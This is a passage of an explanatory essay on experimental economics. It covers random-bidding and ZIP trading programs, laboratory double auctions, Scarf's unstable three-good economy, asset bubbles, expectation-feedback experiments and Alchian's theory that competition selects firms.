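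Their model has no values or costs. Impatient traders place orders at random times to buy or sell immediately at the best available price. Patient traders place orders at random prices and wait, and some of the waiting orders are canceled at random. The model predicts that:

average spread = (*μ* ÷ *α*) × (0.28 + 1.86 × (*σδ* ÷ *μ*)^¾)

Here *μ* is the rate at which impatient orders arrive, in shares, *α* is the rate at which patient orders arrive at each price, *δ* is the cancellation rate, and *σ* is the order size. The price diffusion rate is proportional to *μ*^(5/2) × *δ*^(1/2) × *σ*^(−1/2) × *α*^(−2). If patient orders arrive twice as fast and nothing else changes, the spread should halve and the diffusion rate should fall by three quarters.

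The researchers derived these formulas before looking at the data. They measured the order rates for eleven stocks over 434 trading days between 1998 and 2000, using about six million orders and cancellations. The formulas explained 96% of the variance in spreads between the stocks and 76% of the variance in diffusion rates. The researchers' only free choice was how wide a range of prices to count, which they had to decide because real orders cluster around the best prices.

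Eleven stocks is a small sample, and the test compared stocks with one another instead of forecasting how any of them would change. The model also takes the order rates as given. It can't predict whether bad news will make traders impatient, only how their impatience would affect the spread. Farmer and colleagues compare their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without predicting what any of them will be tomorrow. They also say that intelligent traders are clearly essential for explaining the level of prices.

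The model was less accurate at predicting how far a large order moves the price, because it implied bigger differences between stocks than there were in the data. It also produced prices that reversed direction so often that anyone could have profited by betting on reversals. In real markets, buy orders tend to follow buy orders and sell orders tend to follow sell orders, which offsets this tendency. In a later model by Farmer and others, these runs come from a few large investors who happen to be buying or selling at the same time. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa have since confirmed that model's predictions with nine years of data from the Japanese stock market.

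## What do random bidders get wrong that people get right?

In Gode and Sunder's markets, random bidders that were barred from trading at a loss captured nearly all the gains from trade. Critics do not dispute this result, but they argue that random bidders' prices are close to equilibrium only in certain markets, and that refusing to trade at a loss already takes some intelligence.

### Lopsided markets

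*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that you can estimate random bidders' average price in advance from the traders' values and costs. That average may be far from the equilibrium price.

Suppose ten sellers each have a unit that costs them 50, and five buyers each value a unit at 100. At any price above 50, some sellers go without a sale and have reason to undercut the others, so the equilibrium price is 50. Random buyers bid anywhere from 0 to 100, and random sellers ask anywhere from 50 to 200. A trade requires a bid at least as high as the ask, so both must be between 50 and 100. Among pairs that can trade, the ask averages about 67 and the bid about 83. The trade happens at whichever price came first, so if either is equally likely to come first, the average price is 75.

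In a double auction, the surplus sellers would pull the average price down somewhat, because only the lowest ask counts. But it can't fall to 50, since no seller accepts less than 50 and many get more. People can reach the equilibrium price in such a market, as Smith's traders did when every seller's card showed $3.10 and he used real money.

Random bidders' errors cancel out when prices are as likely to be too high as too low. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) cites Cliff and Bruten's finding that this requires demand to fall about as steeply as supply rises. The market of fourteen doesn't meet this condition, because buyers' values fall in steps of 15 while sellers' costs rise in steps of 5. The highest value is 80 above the equilibrium range and the lowest cost is only 25 below it, so there is more room for prices that are too high.

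Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, simulated 1,000 rounds of this market after adding nine buyers with values of 45 or less and nine sellers with costs of 65 or more, none of whom would trade at equilibrium. Random bidders' prices averaged 67, above the equilibrium range of 55 to 60. The last price of each round averaged 52.6, so prices typically fell past that range instead of stopping in it. The bidders made about seven trades a round instead of six, and some of the low closing prices probably came from buyers who should not have been trading.

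### A program that adjusts its profit margin

Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a program called ZIP, for "zero-intelligence plus". A ZIP seller asks for its cost plus a profit margin, and adjusts the margin after seeing whether other traders' quotes are accepted. If a trade takes place at or above its asking price, it raises its margin, because it could probably have charged more. If another seller accepts a bid at or below that price, or offers to sell at such a price and finds no buyer, the ZIP seller lowers its margin, provided it still has something to sell. ZIP buyers follow the same rules in reverse.

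Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, gives the formula for the size of each change. Leaving out a term that smooths successive changes, it is:

new price = old price + *β* × (target price − old price)

The target is the latest quote with a small random adjustment, and *β* is the learning rate. Suppose a seller with a cost of 50 and a margin of 40% is asking 70, and another seller accepts a bid of 60. If the target is 60 and *β* is 0.2, the first seller's price falls by 2, to 68, and its margin falls to 36%. In the market with ten sellers and five buyers, some sellers always go without a sale, so they keep cutting their margins and push the price toward 50.

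ZIP traders reached equilibrium in markets where random bidders had failed to, and their prices were much closer to those of human traders. Cliff and Bruten said this slightly raised the estimate of how much intelligence a market needs.

ZIP traders can also make money from people. In 2001, researchers at IBM put people and programs in the same double auctions. Cliff reports that ZIP traders earned an average of 103% of the profit theory predicted for them, while the people earned 87.6%. A group can exceed 100% by taking gains that others would have made at equilibrium. The experiment was small. Many of its trades took place away from the equilibrium price, even though the programs can find equilibrium when they trade without people.

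### Replacing every buyer and seller who trades

Even in a symmetric market, random bidders' prices narrow during a round only because the highest-value buyers and lowest-cost sellers tend to trade first and then leave. In most real markets, new buyers and sellers keep arriving. Brewer and colleagues therefore designed a market in which trading never depleted supply or demand.

They ran three experiments, each with 16 Caltech undergraduates who traded for two to three hours and earned about $30 on average. The students' values and costs appeared on their screens as private offers from the experimenters. A buyer might see an offer of 140 for a unit, and would profit by buying one from another student for less. As soon as the buyer used the offer, or after two minutes, the computer passed it to another buyer. Sellers' offers circulated in the same way. The students knew only that new offers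 could appear at any time.

The first market used the same values and costs as the enlarged market of fourteen. The table gives average prices, with standard deviations in brackets, for the five markets with the most detailed results.

| Equilibrium price | Students, first 100 trades | Students, final trades | Random bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–60 | 81.2 (9.2) | 63.4 (2.5) | 78.3 (26.0) |
| 55–60, with steeper demand | 85.1 (7.4) | 75.9 (2.9) | 95.0 (40.7) |
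| 80–85 | 114.3 (9.9) | 104.2 (3.0) | 118.2 (40.6) |
| 180–185 | 159.5 (12.9) | 172.5 (8.8) | 169.6 (31.0) |
| 205–210 | 183.9 (15.7) | 197.4 (2.4) | 193.5 (31.9) |

Random bidders' prices were as scattered after more than a million trades as at the start. This was inevitable, because programs without memory keep drawing prices from the same distribution if the market never changes. Improvement was not guaranteed for the students either, but their prices moved toward equilibrium in all five markets and became much less scattered. When the experimenters changed the values and costs in the first market without telling anyone, the price rose from about 63 to an average of 165 within 75 trades, most of the way to the new equilibrium of 180 to 185.

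But the students' prices stopped short of equilibrium, and in the second market they settled at 76, well above the predicted 55 to 60. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the prediction was wrong because some offers circulate faster than others. A buyer uses an offer of 140 almost immediately, so it soon reappears on another screen, while an offer of 50 may sit unused for two minutes. Over an hour, the market therefore has many more buyers at 140 than at 50. Counting each offer each time it appeared gives an equilibrium that fits the students' prices better.

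This adjustment is less useful for forecasting, because nobody knows how fast offers will circulate until trading ends. It also fits the random bidders' average prices. In the first market, their average price was 78, close to their adjusted equilibrium of 80. The clearest difference between the students and the random bidders is therefore that the students came to agree on a price.

Simple learning is enough to produce much of this agreement. In *The effects of periodic and continuous market environments*, Chaggar, Noble and Cliff (2008) ran 500 simulations of ZIP traders in a market where each trader regained the right to trade at a different time. The traders had the same values and costs as in Smith's first test, which Struski and colleagues later gave to language models. Prices were stable around the $2.00 equilibrium after the equivalent of about ten rounds.

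This test was easier than the one the students faced, because supply and demand were symmetric and trading rights returned on a schedule instead of immediately. The ZIP traders' prices also stayed farther from equilibrium than people's did. The researchers' measure of that distance leveled off at 1.8 to 2.0 for ZIP traders, but had fallen below 0.1 for human traders in an earlier experiment by Cliff and Chris Preist. Chaggar and colleagues suspect that the human figure was partly luck, because the sample was so small.

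### Who enforces the ban on losses?

Gode and Sunder described the ban on trading at a loss as a budget constraint that the market imposes on traders. Gjerstad and Shachat argue that traders themselves decide not to trade at a loss. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than they have. But to stop a buyer from bidding more than a unit is worth to them, it would have to find out that value and confiscate any money they have above it.

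The difference is clearer when a buyer wants two units. Suppose the first is worth 100 to them and the second 60. If they bring 160 to the market, a budget constraint would let them bid 150 for the first unit and lose 50 on it. To prevent this, the program has to compare each bid with the value of that unit. Economists use the term "individual rationality" for refusing trades that leave one worse off.

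The constrained and unconstrained programs followed the same auction rules and differed only in this refusal. The constrained programs were therefore more efficient because they behaved differently as traders, although the experimenters had imposed that behavior.

Gjerstad and Shachat also point out that the high efficiency of constrained programs should not have been surprising. In 1975, Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter proved that if traders propose random exchanges but never accept one that harms them, they will eventually reach a Pareto optimal outcome, as long as trades do not affect outsiders. Gode and Sunder's market is nearly a special case of this result. The main difference is that its traders could not resell. A buyer who valued a unit at 50 and got one early kept it, even if someone else would have paid 80.

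Another restriction helped the programs. Duffy (2004) notes in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* that traders with several units had to trade them in order, so a buyer could not bid on a less valuable unit before buying the most valuable one. The double auction does not require this, and Duffy thinks it was important to the results.

Sunder now calls the ban on losses a weak form of individual rationality, and says his analysis assumes traders have the judgment to avoid losses. But he considers this requirement almost the same as a budget constraint. He still claims that, with suitable rules, a market can do well without traders maximizing their profits, as long as they avoid losses.

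That is still a substantial claim, but avoiding losses takes more judgment with some goods than with others. A manufacturer usually has a fair idea of what a unit costs to make, so it can easily refuse to sell at a loss. Someone buying a used car or a share in a company may have no idea what it is worth, and working that out is most of the difficulty. The laboratory experimenters removed that difficulty by telling each trader what a unit cost them or was worth to them.

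### Could a smarter trader exploit simple ones?

Simple traders are a poor model of a real market if they leave large profits for more sophisticated traders, because in a real market somebody would take those profits. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman (2018) tested whether simple traders leave such profits by training a program to trade against them.

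The simulated market had 16 traders and a market maker, a program that continually offers to buy and to sell. They traded a security whose common value changed at random and which was worth more to some traders than to others. Each simple trader picked a random profit from a fixed range and quoted the price that would earn it. If an existing quote offered at least a certain fraction of that profit, the trader took that quote instead. The researchers wrote ten versions of this strategy with different ranges and fractions, and looked for populations in which no trader could gain by switching to another version.

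They then replaced one trader with a program that learned by trial and error over a million simulated markets. It could use any of the ten versions at any moment, choosing based on information such as current quotes and recent prices. In one test, it earned 468.1, compared with 461.8 for the simple traders around it, a gain of 6.3, or 1.4%. The gain averaged about 4.7 against populations drawn from all ten versions. Choosing one of the worse simple versions would have reduced a trader's earnings by more than that.

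The learning program usually set a slightly lower profit target than the simple traders, but set a higher one when current quotes or recent prices were favorable. When the researchers stopped letting the simple traders accept less than their target profit, the learning program's average gain rose to 10.9. Taking good offers therefore accounts for much of the benefit of watching the market.

An earlier contest at the Santa Fe Institute supports the same conclusion. More than 30 trading programs competed for $10,000 in prizes, and a simple program by Todd Kaplan won, beating programs that used forecasting and learning. It waited to take a deal until the gap between the best bid and the best ask was small, a price was unusually good, or time was running out. But Cliff notes that it depends on other traders to make the offers, so it does badly against copies of itself.

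Wright and Wellman conclude that simple traders are a reasonable model if researchers choose their settings carefully, but the traders they used were much less random than Gode and Sunder's. In the test above, Wright and Wellman's traders all asked for a profit of between 380 and 420. The researchers' search had selected this range because no other version did better against it, so the search replaced some of the learning that people do. The learning program could choose only among the same ten versions, so a more flexible trader might have earned more.

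### How much comes from rules, the ban and learning?

Random bidders compare differently with people on efficiency than on price. In Gode and Sunder's five markets, banning random bidding programs from trading at a loss eliminated more than nine tenths of their inefficiency, and the students' learning added nothing to efficiency on average. The effect of the auction rules is harder to isolate because the students and the programs, with and without the ban, all traded under the same rules. But it can be large when many low-value buyers compete with one high-value buyer.

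Learning matters much more for price. Gjerstad and Shachat compared constrained random bidders with people and with a program that uses recent quotes and trades to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted. If a seller with a cost of 50 has an 80% chance of selling at 60, a 50% chance at 70 and a 20% chance at 80, the program offers to sell at 70, which gives the highest expected profit. The median standard deviation of prices within a round was 8.53 for random bidders, 1.74 for the learning programs and 1.70 for people. Learning therefore removed about four fifths of the price variation left by the auction rules and the ban on losses.

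Gode and Sunder could reply that by convergence they meant only that prices get closer to equilibrium by the end of each round. Gjerstad and Shachat think this stretches the word too far. They imagine a grain exchange where the first buyer pays $624 for a wheat contract, the next pays $371 and the third $736, and the last trade of the day happens to be near the equilibrium price. If prices are just as erratic the next day, nobody would say that the market has found the price of wheat.

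Even this weaker convergence requires traders to leave once they have traded. When Brewer and colleagues kept replacing those who left, the auction rules and the ban on losses did not narrow prices over time, so all of the narrowing in the students' markets came from how the students traded. But the students also needed the rules, because they could learn what others would pay or accept only from the bids, asks and trades that the market made public.

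## When do markets fail to settle at the predicted price?

Smith's students reached the equilibrium price, and Brewer's moved toward it, under two conditions. They traded a single good for money, so no other market could affect its price. The experimenters also told them what each unit was worth, so nobody had to guess what someone else would pay for it later. When either condition is missing, prices can circle the equilibrium or move away from it, even if everyone is free to trade.

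### What rational people's demand adds up to

Hildenbrand needed an assumption about incomes because a market of rational people can have a demand curve of almost any shape. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved the general version of this in the 1970s. Their theorem is about excess demand, the amount of a good that people want at given prices minus the amount that exists. If people have ordinary preferences and make the best choices they can afford, total excess demand has three properties:

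- It changes gradually as prices change, without jumps.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price has no effect.
- Its total value over all goods is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

According to the theorem, rationality implies almost nothing else about excess demand. Any pattern with these properties is the excess demand of some possible group of rational consumers, at least while no price is close to zero. An equilibrium is a set of prices at which excess demand is zero for every good. An economy of rational consumers can therefore have several equilibria, and its prices need not move toward any of them.

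Making consumers more alike doesn't necessarily help. Vienneau (2013) quotes the economist S. Abu Turab Rizvi, who explains that an economy behaves like a single person if everyone has the same preferences and divides their spending the same way at every income. Rizvi calls this an extremely special case and says excess demand can remain arbitrary under other assumptions that look favorable. Hildenbrand's result doesn't solve the problem either, because people's incomes here depend on prices, as the rice farmer's did.

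Even a market for one good can have several equilibria. *Equilibrium, Equilibration, Information and Multiple Markets* (Plott, 2001) describes a laboratory market in which sellers offered less of a good once its price was high enough, much as well-paid people may choose to work fewer hours. The price settled at one equilibrium, then left it for a higher one when the experimenters changed demand. When they imposed a price ceiling, the price fell to a lower equilibrium, and when they removed the ceiling, it rose back toward the high one. Supply and demand were the same before, during and after the ceiling, so a forecaster who knew only those could not have predicted which equilibrium to expect. Plott notes that the rise after the ceiling was removed contradicts the usual theory of price changes, because the price jumped over an equilibrium that should have repelled it.

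### Three prices that go in circles

An economy can also have only one equilibrium and never reach it. *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) gives an example with three people and three goods. Suppose Ann owns an apple, Ben a banana and Cal a coconut, and they can trade any fraction of a fruit. Ann wants apples and bananas in equal amounts, and extra apples are no use to her without matching bananas. Ben wants bananas and coconuts in the same way, and Cal wants coconuts and apples. In equilibrium, all three prices are equal and each person exchanges half of their fruit.

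Scarf assumed that the price of each good rises in proportion to its excess demand and falls in proportion to its excess supply. The imaginary auctioneer of economic theory changes prices this way, and allows no trade before equilibrium. Suppose the price of coconuts is fixed at 1, bananas also cost 1, and apples cost 2. Ann wants to sell a third of her apple and buy two thirds of a banana. Cal can afford exactly the third of an apple that Ann wants to sell, so the apple market balances even though apples cost twice their equilibrium price. But Ben wants to sell only half of his banana, so the price of bananas rises.

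The table shows four points on the path that prices then follow.

| Apple price | Banana price | Apples wanted / offered | Bananas wanted / offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.50 | Bananas get more expensive |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 / 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.33 | Apples get cheaper |
| 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.22 / 0.50 | Bananas get cheaper |
| 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.22 | 0.78 / 0.78 | Apples get more expensive |

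After the last row, prices return to those in the first. The price of apples falls whenever bananas cost more than 1 and rises whenever they cost less. The price of bananas rises whenever apples cost more than 1 and falls whenever they cost less. Each price responds to the other price's distance from 1 instead of its own, so neither settles at 1.

Scarf proved that prices can fail to reach equilibrium in an example where all three prices can change. His adjustment rule keeps the sum of the squared prices constant, and in this example the product of the prices also stays constant. If the squares add up to 3, the product is 1 at equilibrium and less than 1 everywhere else. Prices that start with a product of 0.8 therefore never reach equilibrium.

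People who want goods in fixed proportions are an extreme case, but Scarf found similar instability with more ordinary preferences and concluded that it was probably fairly common. He also listed cases where prices are sure to reach an equilibrium under his rule. One is an economy with only two goods, such as a market like Smith's, where people trade one good for money. Another is an economy where all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good increases the excess demand for every other good. Scarf's example violates this condition because when apples get more expensive, Cal can afford fewer of them and wants fewer coconuts to go with them.

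Scarf offered three interpretations of his example: real economies might behave like this, real prices might follow a different rule, or real people's preferences and possessions might not combine in the way the example requires. *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example* (Kumar and Shubik, 2004) showed that the choice of rule matters, since the same equilibrium can be unstable under one adjustment rule and stable under another.

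### Scarf's economy in the laboratory

*Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (Anderson, Plott and colleagues, 2004) reports Scarf's circles in a double auction. There was little reason to expect them there, because a double auction has no auctioneer and people trade at prices other than the equilibrium. The average price in each round followed the path that Scarf's rule predicts, although the pattern within rounds was weak.

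Plott describes the design, which had five people of each type and three goods, one of which was cash. The equilibrium prices of the other two were 40 and 20. In one version, everyone started with the good they had no use for. The price of the first good climbed to about twice its equilibrium level, but by the fourth round both prices were almost exactly at equilibrium. In the other versions, everyone started with one of the two goods they wanted, and prices circled the equilibrium in a direction that depended on which one they started with. Preferences and trading rules were the same in every version, so no one could have predicted from these alone whether the market would settle.

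Plott suspected that the circles might be slowly shrinking, but the sessions were too short to tell. In *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, Goeree and Lindsay (2016) repeated one of the circling versions with six groups of 15 people and found no sign of convergence. During the last seven rounds, no group's average prices were close to equilibrium. Prices moved around the equilibrium in the predicted direction 79 times out of 85.

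As a result, the groups earned only 77% of the maximum total, when giving all the goods to one type of trader would have earned 67%. One type received 51% of the earnings and another only 21%, although the three types would have earned equal amounts at equilibrium.

In *Divergence and Convergence in Scarf Cycle Environments*, Gillen, Hirota and colleagues (2018) changed the preferences so that prices should spiral outward. Over six sessions, the average distance from equilibrium grew from 18 to 37. Participants captured about 75% of the possible gains and usually stopped trading before time ran out, so longer rounds probably would not have helped. The outward trend is clear when the sessions are combined but statistically significant in only two of them individually. The evidence that prices fail to converge is therefore stronger than the evidence that they spiral outward.

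Changing the trading rules can solve the problem. Goeree and Lindsay had another six groups submit lists of how much they would buy at each price, and a computer calculated the prices at which supply matched demand. Prices were near equilibrium from the first round, and efficiency rose to 95%. They restricted the lists so that only one set of prices could balance them, but they tailored these restrictions to Scarf's economy, and a different economy might need different ones.

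Public prices may contribute to the instability. Gillen and colleagues mention simulations by Herbert Gintis in which a similar economy reached equilibrium when traders knew only their own prices. Gintis conjectured that a public price leads everyone to make the same mistake at once. Brewer's students, by contrast, needed public prices to learn.

Scarf's economy is unusual, and having many goods does not by itself stop prices from settling. Plott reviewed experiments with as many as nineteen connected markets and reported that prices reached equilibrium or moved toward it. Experiments with a real auctioneer, however, went very badly. Participants did not have to trade the amounts they named, so they named misleading ones, and many of these experiments ended without a single trade.

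### Bubbles in an asset of known value

Unlike someone who buys an onion to eat, someone who buys a share has reason to care about its price next week, because they may want to sell it. They might rationally pay more than its fundamental value (the value today of the payments it is expected to make) if they think someone else will pay even more.

*Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) tested whether people would do this when they had enough information to calculate the fundamental value. Participants traded an asset for 15 or 30 rounds. At the end of each round, it paid every owner the same random dividend, and everyone knew the probabilities. Suppose each dividend is equally likely to be 0 or 20 cents, and the asset is worthless after 15 rounds. The average dividend is 10 cents, so the fundamental value is $1.50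 in the first round, $1.40 in the second and 10 cents in the last.

In 14 of the 22 experiments, the price rose above the fundamental value and later crashed. These bubbles became less common as traders gained experience. Porter and Smith report in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* that only experience shared by the group had reliably brought prices to fundamental value. One explanation is that a trader who understands the asset can still expect to profit from a bubble if others don't understand the asset. Once the whole group has been through a crash, that expectation is harder to sustain.

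Although the price was wrong, its movements were partly predictable. Smith, Suchanek and Williams found that it tended to change from one round to the next according to this formula:

change in price = −(average dividend) + *b* × (bids − offers in the previous round)

Here *b* is a positive number. If traders submitted equal numbers of bids and offers, the price fell by one average dividend, as the fundamental value did. Extra bids, which the researchers attributed to hopes of selling at a profit, held the price up. Someone who only counted bids and offers could therefore have predicted part of the next price change. Economists have since produced similar bubbles and crashes with nearly random bidding programs, though these needed more structure than Gode and Sunder's.

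### Forecasts that fulfill themselves

In these markets, people had to forecast prices and also decide how to trade. Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, isolated the forecasting. Six people in each market predicted the price for 50 rounds and earned money only for accuracy, while a computer did the trading. Apart from small random shocks, it set the price as follows:

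price today = (average forecast of tomorrow's price + 3) ÷ 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. A buyer who expects to collect 3 and then sell for 60 should pay 60 today, because 60 in the bank would also grow to 63. The fundamental value is 60. Participants could calculate it by dividing the dividend by the interest rate, but they did not know the pricing formula.

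Large bubbles developed in five of the six markets. The researchers had capped the price at 1,000, almost 17 times the fundamental value. They attributed the bubbles to trend-chasing, meaning that participants expected recent price changes to continue. If the last two prices were 70 and 80, people who expect the price to keep rising by 10 a round will predict 90 for today and 100 for tomorrow. Their forecast for tomorrow makes today's price 103 ÷ 1.05, or about 98. The price has now risen by 18 instead of 10, so they will predict an even larger increase next time.

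Knowing the fundamental value would not have helped a participant much during a bubble. If the others expect a price of about 200, the price will be roughly 193, and someone who predicts 60 will earn nothing, even though 60 is the fundamental value. Under this design, participants also had no way to bet against the bubble. But letting people trade doesn't necessarily keep prices closer to fundamental value. In a later experiment, prices were farther from it when participants chose how much to trade than when they only made forecasts.

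*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) provides the clearest comparison. The experiment, first described in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), divided 78 people into 13 markets of six and again paid them for accurate forecasts. Some markets had positive feedback, where higher price expectations raised the price, as with a speculative asset. The others had negative feedback, as with a crop. If farmers expect a high price, they plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price.

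Kirchkamp, in *Discussion of "Price Stability and Volatility in Markets"*, gives the two formulas, which again include small random shocks:

positive feedback: price = (20 ÷ 21) × (3 + average forecast)

negative feedback: price = (20 ÷ 21) × (123 − average forecast)

| Average forecast | Price with positive feedback | Price with negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.5 | 69.5 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
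| 70 | 69.5 | 50.5 |

The equilibrium price is 60 under both negative and positive feedback, and a change in the average forecast moves the price by the same amount but in opposite directions. Prices quickly converged to equilibrium with negative feedback, but with positive feedback they often fluctuated widely or stayed away from 60 for a long time.

This difference depends on how people respond to their mistakes as well as on the formulas. If everyone predicted the previous price, the gap between the price and 60 would shrink by about 5% a round in both kinds of market. With negative feedback, though, a group that predicts 70 sees a price of 50.5, an error of almost 20, and has good reason to change its forecast. With positive feedback, the same group sees a price of 69.5, an error of only 0.5, and has no reason to think anything is wrong.

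Negative feedback also discourages people from copying each other. Someone who expects the others to predict too high a price should predict a low one, which brings the average closer to 60. With positive feedback, the best forecast is close to everyone else's. Becker's random consumers were predictable as a group only because they chose independently, and positive feedback rewards people for matching each other instead.

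Other experiments support the result for negative feedback. According to an old theory of farm prices, a market can swing between glut and shortage forever if farmers always expect last year's price. Plott reports that such cycles appear briefly in the laboratory and then die out, even when the theory predicts they will grow.

### What can an outsider check?

| Condition | Prices are more likely to settle if | How an outsider could check |
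|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Expecting a high price lowers the price | See whether people buy to use or to resell, and whether producers can respond |
| Strength of positive feedback | A forecast moves the price by much less than its own size | Look at interest rates and how soon buyers resell |
| Links between goods | There is only one good besides money, or the goods are gross substitutes | Estimate from sales how the price of one good affects demand for the others |
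| Trading rules | They suit the goods being traded | Read the rules and run trials |
| Shared experience | The same people have traded the same asset together before | Look at trading records |

The direction of feedback is the most useful of these conditions, because an outsider can often infer it from what is for sale. A market has negative feedback if farmers have to plant before knowing the price and their customers eat the crop. But many markets have both kinds of feedback. When people expect house prices to rise, some buy houses to resell, which raises prices now, and builders start new houses, which lowers prices later. The outcome depends on how strongly and quickly each group responds, which an outsider has to measure.

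When positive feedback is strong, wrong forecasts look nearly right because the price moves almost as far as the forecasts do. *Positive Expectations Feedback Experiments and Number Guessing Games* (Sonnemans and Tuinstra, 2008) compares asset markets with games in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, such as two thirds. Players of these games usually get close to the equilibrium within a few rounds, and Sonnemans and Tuinstra concluded that weaker feedback explains most of the difference from asset markets. In Hommes's formula, a forecast that is 10 too high raises the price by 9.5 when the interest rate is 5%, and by 9.9 when it is 1%. Lowering the rate from 5% to 1% therefore makes mistakes harder to notice, and it also raises the fundamental value from 60 to 300.

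Links between goods are harder to check. An outsider may not need to know what anyone is thinking, but would need sales data over a wide range of prices and, in an economy like Scarf's, data on who owns what. Assuming that everyone is rational can't replace these data, because Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed that rational people can produce markets that settle or markets that don't.

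## Does survival make firms act as if they maximized profit?

As in the market of fourteen, competition can drive out a high-cost seller whatever the seller intended. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, built a general theory on this kind of elimination. He argued that economists can predict how an industry will change even if none of its firms knows how to maximize profit. Other economists soon extended his argument to claim that the firms that survive in a competitive industry are the ones that maximize profit.

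Alchian was responding to a dispute about how businessmen make decisions. In 1939, the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs, not by comparing the extra revenue and extra cost of one more unit, as textbooks assumed. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, Roy Harrod suggested the same year that a kind of natural selection might favor profit-maximizing decisions anyway. In 1946, Richard Lester and Fritz Machlup argued over whether businessmen make the textbook calculation, but Alchian thought the answer didn't matter.

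### Why "maximize profit" is not an instruction

Suppose a bakery can open a second shop nearby, which will earn between 90 and 110, or one across town, which is equally likely to earn 300 or lose 60. The goal of maximizing profit doesn't determine which shop the owner should open, because either could turn out to earn more, though a year later it may be clear which would have. The owner could choose the shop with the higher average profit, which is the one across town at 120, but that rule leaves out risk, and an owner who can't afford to lose 60 has good reason to reject it.

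Alchian took this point from the economist Gerhard Tintner, but he had also seen how inaccurate business forecasts can be. At the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded mainly by the US Air Force, he tested the formulas that contractors used to predict the labor needed to build airplanes. For a run of 1,000 planes, the formulas were wrong by an average of 25% (Levallois, 2008, *One Analogy Can Hide Another*).

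His next premise is that survival depends on the profits a firm actually makes, whether through good planning or luck. The firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so it can survive without making the largest possible profit.

To show how much an observer can predict from this alone, Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations. Someone who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be on that road, because everyone else will run out of gas. If the gas stations moved to another road, some travelers stranded there could set off again, and the traffic would seem to have switched roads even though no traveler had.

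The prediction holds only if at least one traveler takes the right road, which is nearly certain with thousands of travelers but not with three. Alchian therefore distinguished the chance that some firm tries a method from the chance that the method survives once tried.

### A wage increase that no firm responds to

Alchian's main economic example is a rise in wages. Suppose there are two kinds of bakery, and neither ever changes its methods.

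| | Hours of labor per batch | Other costs | Total cost at a wage of 10 | Total cost at a wage of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand bakery | 8 | 20 | 100 | 116 |
| Machine bakery | 4 | 60 | 100 | 108 |

If hand and machine bakeries each make half the bread, a batch takes six hours of labor on average. If the wage then rises to 12 and the price of a batch settles at 110, hand bakeries lose 6 per batch and machine bakeries earn a profit of 2. As hand bakeries close and machine bakeries expand, average labor per batch falls from six hours toward four.

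If an interviewer asked every baker whether the wage increase had made them use less labor, each would say no. Alchian concluded that such questionnaires can't show whether the standard analysis of costs is right about an industry. His own prediction gives the direction of the change but not its speed.

### A million pairs tossing coins

A firm's long survival is weak evidence of skill if it could be due to luck. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the scores are level again. After *n* tosses, the share of pairs still playing is about √(2 ÷ (π*n*)).

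| Time | Pairs still playing |
|---|---|
| Two tosses | 500,000 |
| One day | 4,700 |
| One year | 246 |
| Ten years | 78 |
| 100 years | 25 |
| 1,000 years | 8 |

Alchian's own figures were slightly higher, at a hundred-odd pairs after ten years and a dozen or so after a thousand.

Age predicts survival in this game. A new pair has a 25 in a million chance of lasting a century, but a pair that has already lasted ten years has a nearly one in three chance. After ten years, one player is usually thousands of tosses ahead, so the scores will probably take a long time to level. An old firm with large reserves may be in the same position.

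Alchian wrote that nobody can infer anything from a firm's having lasted a hundred years without knowing how many firms started out and what risks they took. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, use his theory to argue that apparent defects of profitable firms, such as excessive bureaucracy, may help by limiting the effects of people's biases. That could be true, but Manne and Zywicki also treat the persistence of these features as strong evidence for it, which is the kind of inference that the coin-tossing example gives reason to doubt.

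### Copying and experimenting

Alchian started by assuming that firms act at random, to see what selection could do alone. He did not believe that real firms act this way, and he then added two things that people do when they can't calculate the best choice.

One option for a firm is to copy others that have done well. This would explain why businessmen follow customary rules for markups, accounting and advertising, including the pricing rule that Hall and Hitch had found. Copying also protects a manager from blame if things go wrong. And because people copy imperfectly, they sometimes find something better by accident, which others then copy.

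The other is trial and error. Alchian doubted that this would lead a firm to the best possible choice, and compared such a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of its rock, but it may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. Business conditions also keep changing. If a bakery raises its price in the week of a festival and earns more, the owner can't tell whether the price or the festival was the cause.

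Alchian therefore warned against assuming that firms end up doing what they would have done with perfect foresight. Selection can only favor methods that firms have tried. If a third baking method would cost 90 a batch but nobody has thought of it, machine bakeries will still take over the industry.

### From better than rivals to best possible

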